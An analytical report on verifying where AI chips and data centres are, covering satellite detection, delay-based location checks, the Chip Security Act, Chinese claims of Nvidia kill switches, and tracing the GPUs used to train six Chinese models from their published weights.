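The second site is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image showing an 8 MW substation and the place for a 150 MW one. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the second, so the federation's analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's announcements were broadly consistent with this. Epoch's cooling method produces an estimate of 200 to 500 MW for the site, a range that includes the published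 300 MW but would be too wide to settle most disputes.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35, which the federation calls a clear violation. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and it later received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. A commissioned flight over the site revealed the 35 turbines, although the federation argues that satellite images could have shown them too. A count of turbines doesn't show how many were running.

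### The planned data centres in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two regions in western China. Its reporters had examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 projects, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. These documents show what the developers said they wanted but, as The Decoder notes, not how anyone would obtain the chips. A developer might also name the best available chip to impress investors or local officials, then install something else.

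Fewer projects had evidence of construction. At least seven were under construction or had put work out to tender by June 2025, and Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed a building site outside Yiwu, in the Xinjiang desert. This shows that somebody was spending money on the plans, but not that any restricted chips had arrived, so the headline's "secures" goes beyond the evidence.

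About 80,500 of the chips were for a single state-owned site in Yiwu, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. At 1 to 1.3 kW per chip, those chips would need 80 to 105 MW, so the cooling equipment should be visible in satellite images. The remaining 34,500 or so would average roughly 1,000 per project, or about 1 MW, which is easy to miss. One of the smaller plans, by the energy company Nyocor, was for about 2,000 chips.

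US officials doubted in 2025 that China could get so many restricted chips, and Nvidia argued that smuggled hardware was a poor basis for large data centres. Unnamed officials later estimated that smugglers had brought in more than 115,000 chips, but that is a national total, so it doesn't show that any went to Yiwu. Some H200s have now entered China legally, so even a photograph of H200s in a Yiwu hall would be good evidence of smuggling only if it came with a delivery date or a serial number.

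The buildings could also end up with Chinese chips. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images would show much the same halls and cooling towers whether the racks held Huawei's chips or Nvidia's.

### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW detection limit mainly on a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his tests it recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are a very small sample, since a program that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

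Cooling also gives a physical reason to expect a limit around this size. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers or large chillers would look odd on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

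But recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than searching a whole province for one. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find without a known location, and it concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, which would probably draw more than 10 MW. So 10 MW is better read as the size above which analysts will often recognise an undisguised site in satellite images if they know where to look.

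An analyst looking for one hidden site would also have to rule out hundreds of large data centres, or tens of thousands of small ones. A 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. This was probably an undercount, because the data missed many corporate and Chinese facilities. The same report estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

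Electricity records could help where a utility shares them, since data centres use a lot of power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A data centre drawing around 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Disguise makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on satellites to find secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

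### Data centres under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* also considers how observers could find a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods. Existing projects are much smaller. A partly submerged facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat. The rise in water temperature equals the power divided by the heat capacity of the seawater flowing past each second. If 200 MW of heat entered a current 100 metres wide and mixed through the top 10 metres, a flow of 0.17 metres per second would keep the rise to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster. In calm water, the paper calculates a rise of about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the layers mix less, so the heat would be easier to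 detect in a sheltered bay.

Sound would travel further. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a floating sensor might detect the cluster's hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, which would usually put the sensor inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so confirming the source would probably require a sonar survey of the seabed.

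Construction would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that such a cluster needs. Observers could track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. Repairs would also bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Not all of these interruptions would require repairs, but there might be enough repairs to make the site conspicuous or very expensive to operate.

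### Remote sites, private power and military neighbours

A remote location is very weak evidence of a site's purpose, as the desert example showed, and it is even weaker evidence in western China. The region has plenty of solar, wind and coal power, and the government encourages companies to build there through its "east data, west computing" programme, which Hanso (2025) describes in *More Than Meets the AI*. China already had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023.

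An independent power supply could hide a site's consumption from the grid operator. But commercial developers also install their own generators, so they can open sooner than a grid connection would allow. Gas turbines are a poor way to stay unnoticed, because they are visible from above and need an air-quality permit in the United States. Epoch AI expects almost every large site to connect to the grid eventually. A site that still had no grid connection after several years, even though connecting was possible and cheaper, would therefore be more suspicious than a new site with turbines.

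An adjacent military base is probably the strongest of these clues. Suppose 30% of concealed military data centres stand beside a base, compared with 5% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises a 2% probability that a site is a concealed military data centre to 11%. Even this ratio may be too high in a district with many bases, or where a former base has become an industrial park. Bases and data centres both need land and a good power supply, so they may end up side by side by chance. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that a substation next to a data centre may serve somebody else.

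These clues often occur together, so an analyst shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent. A desert site is more likely to need its own generators, and it is also more likely to be near a military base, because armies often choose empty land. A private road or power line from the base to the data centre would be better evidence of a connection. Finding neither would be much weaker evidence against one, because an army can rent chips in a commercial data centre hundreds of kilometres away.

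## Checking a chip's location, and the fear of hidden controls

A satellite image can show a data hall but not whether it contains the chips an exporter sent there. A regulator could instead check over the internet by measuring how long each chip takes to respond to a message. American lawmakers are close to requiring this or some other location check for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Chinese officials have accused Nvidia of selling chips that can already be tracked and shut down remotely.

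### Distance from delay

In delay-based location verification, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, usually a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and replies. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in fibre-optic cable and 300 km in a vacuum. If the server gets a reply after 10 ms, or about 5 ms each way, the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km, assuming the signal went by fibre. Someone cheating might use a faster radio or satellite link, but no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, so the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away.

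The real distance is usually much shorter, because the chip needs time to sign and internet traffic takes detours. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York. The cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travelled 11,050 km by way of Stockholm and Munich.

One server can only place the chip inside a circle. Suppose a server in Bangkok gets a reply in 10 ms. The chip could still be in China, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is a little over 800 km from Bangkok. If a server in Singapore also gets a reply in 10 ms, the chip must be in the area where the two circles overlap. Even light in a vacuum can travel only about 1,500 km each way in that time, and no part of mainland China is that close to Singapore, so the second reply rules out the mainland. More servers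 would shrink the area further.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. A chip in Shanghai can't answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, in less than 25 ms. The server's challenge has to be random because an owner who could predict it could send the answer early.

A smuggler could set up an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shanghai, but that computer would have to forward each challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature. If someone copied the chip's key, the computer in Malaysia could sign the challenges itself, without that delay. James Petrie, a security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), says that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel warn in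 *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access, which a smuggler would have, might still extract such keys. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

### What a slow reply means

A fast, properly signed reply is nearly conclusive evidence of a chip's location as long as the signing key is safe, but a slow one is ambiguous. IAPS applied the vacuum speed-of-light limit to real ping times and found that perhaps more than half of the checks would fail to confirm an honest location because the network was slow. If every diverted chip and half of the honest ones fail, a failed check has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 5% suspicion of diversion to only about 10%.

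A change in response time is more informative. If a chip has answered in 5 ms for a year and suddenly takes 40 ms, someone may have moved it, although the operator may also have switched network providers. An owner who deliberately slows every reply would make the area where the chip could be suspiciously large. AI Frontiers notes that this area could cover the whole globe.

The test is harder near borders. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul would need a reply within 4 ms to rule out Qingdao, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, which leaves less than 0.7 ms. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a location mandate, claims a median accuracy of about 60 miles and concludes that delay checks can identify the right country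 almost perfectly. That may be true for Malaysia and China, but it's unlikely for Gdansk and Kaliningrad, because half of the errors would be larger than 60 miles (about 100 km).

GPS is far more precise, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200.

### Pings, audits and certificates

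Engineers have already demonstrated delay checks, or pings, on Nvidia's H100 using Google cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. Even the upper figure is the price of only about 400 H100s at $30,000 each. Renting existing cloud servers or covering only the likely smuggling routes would reduce the cost.

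The most systematic comparison is a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three researchers, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were each verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

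The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That is strong support for pings as a first check, because nobody knows the real values and the result held for all the values tested. But running more scenarios can't correct a mistake they all share, such as a wrong assumption about how smugglers would respond. The comparison was also per dollar, so an inspection could still be better than a ping at any single site.

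The cheapest option is an owner's certificate, in which a company declares that its chips are where they should be. This makes some sense for a large American cloud company that would lose a lot if regulators caught it lying, but not for a front company, which would sign whatever it had to.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Less than $1 million in total, or up to $12.5 million a year | Chips that are running and connected | Copied keys, and slow replies from honest chips |
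| On-site audits | High, mostly for labour | Any chips at the site, including unplugged ones | Staged visits, and chips that move afterwards |
| Owners' certificates | Low | Whatever the owner lists | The owner may lie |

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive. They are most useful where pings don't work. A server in a crate can't answer a ping, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a shipment was in a Bangkok warehouse or on its way to China, but an inspector could open the crates. Feldgoise and his colleagues also see inspections as a supplement to pings, particularly for follow-up when something looks wrong.

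### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. In June 2026 one of its House sponsors, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text for the annual defence act. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be any of these:

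- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted server
- another method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies, so the Act might never lead to pings for many chips. The department would have to report its plans to Congress within 210 days and publish draft rules within 270. It could make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It could also waive the requirements if they would put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

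The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore not cover chips already installed abroad unless they move or change hands, although Commerce could still check where they are.

The wording on audits may be too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix this in its rules without another vote in Congress.

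The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Senator Tim Scott had agreed the day before to include it in the final defence package. His approval was the last the negotiators needed. The three chip bills in the package had reportedly changed very little, but Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching it to the defence act cuts the debate short.

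### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is fair if it means untested at full scale, since a demonstration on a few H100s is weak evidence of how the technology would work on millions of chips across thousands of networks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, notes that trade groups want the technology validated on a global scale before any mandate. Without a mandate, however, hardly anyone would deploy it on that scale. IAPS suggests starting with chips at particularly high risk of diversion, which would at least provide some of the missing data.

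Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law opposed the 2025 version, arguing that a flaw in the location mechanism could reveal where sensitive chips are or give attackers a way to disable them. It cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting the government listen in. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the part that gave the government access. The comparison has limits, because Clipper was designed to expose the content of conversations and a ping exposes only a delay and a signature. Still, a chip that answers outside messages gives attackers more to probe, and a bug in how it answers could affect every chip of that model.

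The centre also points out that a ping can't show who controls a chip, since a chip in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, has given a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Infobae reported that he also said he had not asked why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily.

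This is the recollection of one politician, who is campaigning for the bill. It is plausible, though, because AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia itself had said it was technically feasible to build a system that transmits "limited telemetry", including location. Neither statement shows that Nvidia could secure such a system against a determined smuggler.

Nvidia has since taken some steps towards tracking its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some AI-specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that it could verify their chips' identities and locations for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*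 reported that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

That number is only about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide total, although the total includes chips from other makers. The tool also depends on the customer, and a smuggler three sales down the chain isn't one of Nvidia's customers. But the new rule could help with a cloud start-up like OBON, since Nvidia could ask why thousands of delivered servers had never appeared in the system. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed a specific penalty for customers who don't comply.

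### The accusation against the H20

The Chinese government has the opposite worry, that American chips already send information to someone in the United States. On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, its weaker chip for China. According to a press report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation, saying its chips had no back doors (hidden ways into a device), kill switches or spyware.

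The regulator may have been thinking of the American debate. A few months earlier, Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips. He planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan had called for the government to explore location verification. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that Washington wanted such controls. But Foster was describing what engineers could do with the chips and what he wanted regulators to require, which is not evidence that Nvidia had shipped H20s with a working tracker or a shutdown command.

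Neither side's statement should much change an estimate of whether the chips have a back door. The regulator had reason to raise the alarm even without one, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia would presumably have denied a back door whether or not it had built one. Its denial deserves a little more weight because it was so categorical, and Nvidia would lose customers all over the world if it were caught lying.

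In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments at high risk of diversion to China, though not in the chips' circuits. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report, which cites two people with direct knowledge. These trackers can follow a crate while the servers inside are switched off, which a ping can't do.

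These trackers show that American officials are willing to hide equipment in commercial shipments. A Chinese buyer might reasonably think other tampering slightly more likely, and would be sensible to search the packaging and the server case. But using them also suggests that officials had no easier way to locate the chips. If every Nvidia chip secretly transmitted its position to Washington, officials would have less reason to plant devices in selected shipments.

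### Locating, collecting and disabling

The dispute over the H20 mixes up three different functions. Each needs different technology and would leave different evidence.

A chip needs only a key and a way to answer challenges to report its location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers that a delay check would show neither what a customer is doing with a chip nor exactly where it is. If Chinese engineers found that an H20 can sign a challenge, they would have found a normal security feature that lets a data centre confirm the chip is genuine. The feature would make location checks possible, but finding it would not show that anyone was running them.

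Collecting data can be more intrusive. Chips already measure their temperature and power use, which operators need to keep their machines running. If the chips also send these measurements to the manufacturer, the manufacturer could learn how heavily a customer uses them. Copying the customer's model or documents would be much worse, and much harder to hide, because the files would have to leave the building.

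Disabling a chip requires the ability to change how it works. People usually fear a kill switch triggered by a message from abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes another possibility, from a 2024 proposal by RAND, an American research organisation. A chip would be licensed for a limited amount of processing. Its owner would have to renew the licence periodically, and the chip could stop without receiving any message if the licence ran out.

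The Chip Security Act is about location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the 2025 draft left the questions of slowing chips down and collecting telemetry to a later study, and prohibited features that could disable chips without due process. Huizenga's June 2026 text is weaker, saying only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Foster plans a separate bill for 2027 that would make advanced chips verify a licence before they connect. A Chinese buyer who worries about remote disabling can therefore point to a real proposal, but the location bill that Congress is about to vote on doesn't require remote disabling.

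### Looking for a hidden control

One way investigators could look for a hidden control is to review the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and manages its basic functions. An undocumented command that stops the chip would be strong evidence that someone can disable it, especially if a second laboratory got the same result. Reviewers need the source code and a way to confirm that it matches what the chip runs. They would also have to repeat the review after every update, because an update could add new functions.

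Another method is to connect a server to an isolated network and record everything it sends. Unexplained encrypted messages to an outside address would be suspicious, although many products contact their makers to look for updates or report faults. If the server sent nothing, that would be strong evidence that its chips don't constantly report their location. It would be much weaker evidence against an expiring licence or a kill switch, which need not send anything before someone uses it.

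Specialists can also open a chip and compare its circuits with the design. This might reveal a radio or an extra processor, but it usually destroys the chip and provides little evidence about chips from other batches. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several, with neutral third parties carrying out the checks. Some components have already been independently reviewed. PUFsecurity (2026), a vendor, announced that its key-storage technology had passed an outside assessment of resistance to physical attack. This helps protect keys, but the component is a tiny part of a server.

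Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a chip has a hidden control. A firmware review would find half of such controls, traffic monitoring 30% and a hardware examination 20%. If the methods are independent, a control has a 28% chance of escaping all three (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), and three clean results would lower the estimate to about 3%. But someone skilled enough to fool the firmware reviewers would probably have thought about the other tests too. If every control that passes the review also passes the other tests, the estimate falls only to about 5%.

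Testing can't reduce the chance of a hidden control to zero, because a control might respond only to one secret 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Even if testers found something suspicious, a deliberate back door and a programming mistake can look the same. Investigators would need design documents, internal messages or a witness to show that someone had put it there on purpose.

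An owner who can't rule out hidden controls can still reduce the risk by keeping the chips off the internet and inspecting updates before installing them. Remote commands then have no obvious way to reach the chips, although an expiring licence could still stop them from working. But isolated chips also can't answer the pings used to check their location, so an American regulator couldn't tell a careful operator protecting secrets from a smuggler who had disconnected the chips without someone visiting the site.

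## Hardware traces in published models

A location check can't reach a chip that stays off the internet, but the chip's user may publish the model it produces. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads UnemploymentLabs, published *Chinese frontier AI models carry the fingerprint of export-controlled GPUs*, the analysis behind the dispute over the six Chinese models. Using only a model's published weights, his method can identify the group of chips that created its starting weights.

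### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training, a developer has to give every weight a starting value. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, takes these values from a pseudorandom number generator called Philox. The numbers look random, but an input called the seed determines all of them, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A large model has billions of weights, so the chip splits the job among many parallel workers, called threads. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares this to filling a long row of boxes. The workers take turns along the row, each placing the next number from its own fixed list. With 48 workers, worker 1 puts its first three numbers in boxes 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers, the same numbers go in boxes 1, 41 and 81.

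Only the first 40 boxes get the same number both times. Box 41 gets worker 1's second number if there are 40 workers but worker 41's first number if there are 48, and every later box differs too. In DePue's simplified version of the example, 6% of the values end up in the same place, as they would in a row of about 640 boxes.

The number of threads on a chip depends on how many processing units it has. Nvidia calls these units streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and a large enough job uses 2,048 threads on each.

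| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

With the same seed, an H100 and a B300 would produce the same values for only about the first 270,000 weights in a block that may contain hundreds of millions.

The layout identifies a group of chips but not the exact product. It can't distinguish the H100, which the United States has restricted since 2022, from the H800, which Nvidia designed to sell to China under the first version of the rules. A Hopper trace is therefore weak evidence about legality. Both Blackwell groups contain only chips barred from China.

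### Finding the seed and the layout

Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive. A language model's vocabulary usually includes symbols that never appear in its training text, and training may leave their weights almost untouched. Other weights change but keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to DePue's report.

An analyst can detect even a weak correlation by comparing enough weights. Suppose the right seed and layout produce values that have a correlation of 0.01 with the published weights. Across 100 million weights, a wrong guess typically gives a correlation of about 0.0001 by chance (1 divided by the square root of 100 million), so the right guess stands out by 100 standard deviations.

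DePue tried roughly six trillion combinations of seed and layout. A wrong guess has about a 1 in 780 billion chance of reaching 7 sigma, so a search of that size should produce about eight such matches by chance. According to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, DePue calculated that the strongest accidental match would be near 8 sigma. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. DePue also tested the recovered settings on weights he had left out of the search.

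These numbers effectively rule out luck, but not a mistake in the method, such as a wrong assumption about how chips arrange the values. The tests on real chips are therefore more persuasive than a higher sigma would be.

### Tests on real chips

DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the six newer models. He then ran unmodified PyTorch with that seed on both generations of chip.

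| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Reproduced all 57,344 surviving values | No match |
| B300 (Blackwell) | No match | Reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit |

A row is one line in a table of weights. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, 16 of the other 24 rows were highly correlated with the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. Changing the seed by one broke the matches. DePue selected the 469 rows for the test, so the 95% success rate doesn't mean that 95% of the model's starting weights survived.

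A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 preserved rows that DePue tested for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, describes this as a very high correlation, a phrase that may mean less than an exact match. The readings for the other four models are based on the statistical search.

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and its results matched every time. That is reassuring, but a method that is wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. The mix of chips also matters, because a faulty method that labelled every model Hopper would pass a test consisting mostly of Hopper models. More models to test may be hard to find. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded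 models on the company's model-sharing platform, found that few developers say what hardware they trained on.

### The AMD alternative

DePue found one other chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X. It normally has 304 processing units, but when he ran one with only 148 or 152 active, it reproduced the Blackwell layouts.

Nvidia and AMD chips differ slightly in how they perform one of the calculations. DePue found 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where this difference should show. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which rules out AMD for that model. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them.

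The same test was inconclusive for the other five. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is strong for the 148-unit layout, since there is no obvious reason to switch off 156 of a chip's 304 units. It is somewhat weaker for the 152-unit layout, which someone could get by splitting each chip evenly in two.

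| Model | Developer | Layout | Tested on a real Blackwell chip | AMD excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 148 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 152 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 152 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 152 | No | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 148 | No | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 152 | No | No |

Other evidence makes AMD less likely for some of these models. DeepSeek evidently had Nvidia's Blackwell chips for V4-Flash, so it probably used them for V4-Pro too. US officials had separately accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300. The identification is weakest for Ling-3.1-flash, which has the 152-unit layout but no physical test or earlier public allegation of this kind to support it. Even if Ant Group used AMD chips, the MI300X also needs a US licence for export to China.

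### Outside checks and replies

DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked his results, but he did not name them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, so their staff are not neutral reviewers, although this matters less for a calculation that others can repeat. He published his code, but according to Soha, which cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, the public files covered only five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by then.

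An outside group could repeat the test fairly cheaply, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash is free to download and cloud companies rent out B300s. A successful repeat by someone with no connection to American AI companies would remove most of the remaining doubt about that model. It would remove less of the doubt about the four models that haven't been physically tested, which need tests of their own.

The four developers did not reply in the mid-November coverage, but this is weak evidence, because a company that rented the chips legally might also prefer not to discuss its suppliers. A developer could dispute the finding by releasing its training logs or naming the data centre it used.

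### From starting weights to training

Several news reports made stronger claims than DePue did. Fernholz wrote in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the models bear fingerprints "from training on Blackwell chips", but later added that they were not necessarily trained entirely on Nvidia chips. The Vanguard quotes DePue's more careful wording, that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training".

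Creating the starting weights takes very little time compared with training, so a developer could do it on one Blackwell server, save the result and train the model on thousands of older chips. The layout doesn't depend on how many chips the developer had.

The 24 comparison models suggest that this is uncommon. Developers usually disclose the chips they trained on, whereas DePue's method identifies the chips that created the starting weights. If the two agreed in all 24 cases, developers probably tend to use the same type of chip for both. This makes sense, because the training program can create the starting weights itself when it begins. But the comparison may not apply to Chinese developers, because a company short of Blackwell chips has more reason than most to mix generations.

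They could also have trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to train large models from scratch. If so, the main alternative to Blackwell is Hopper, which these companies had used before.

The chip that created a model's starting weights can differ from the chips its developer used later, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code shows. Most of the model's weights carry a Hopper trace, but a small part matches a B200 or B300, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Moonshot seems to have started with older weights and added new ones on a Blackwell chip. It could also have done much of the later training on Blackwell chips, and the older weights would still carry the Hopper trace.

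DePue also found Hopper traces in the latest models he examined from five other Chinese developers, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. These companies may not have had Blackwell chips, or they may have used them only to continue training older models. Some published models have no usable hardware trace, so failing to find one doesn't show that a developer used permitted chips.

### How many chips

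According to Barik in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*, DePue also estimated that the developers used about 12,000 Blackwell chips for five training runs, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. The estimates for single runs include about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*.

These numbers don't come from the hardware trace. In general, an analyst estimates the computation a model needed from its size and the amount of training data, and then divides:

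number of chips = total computation ÷ (speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × training time)

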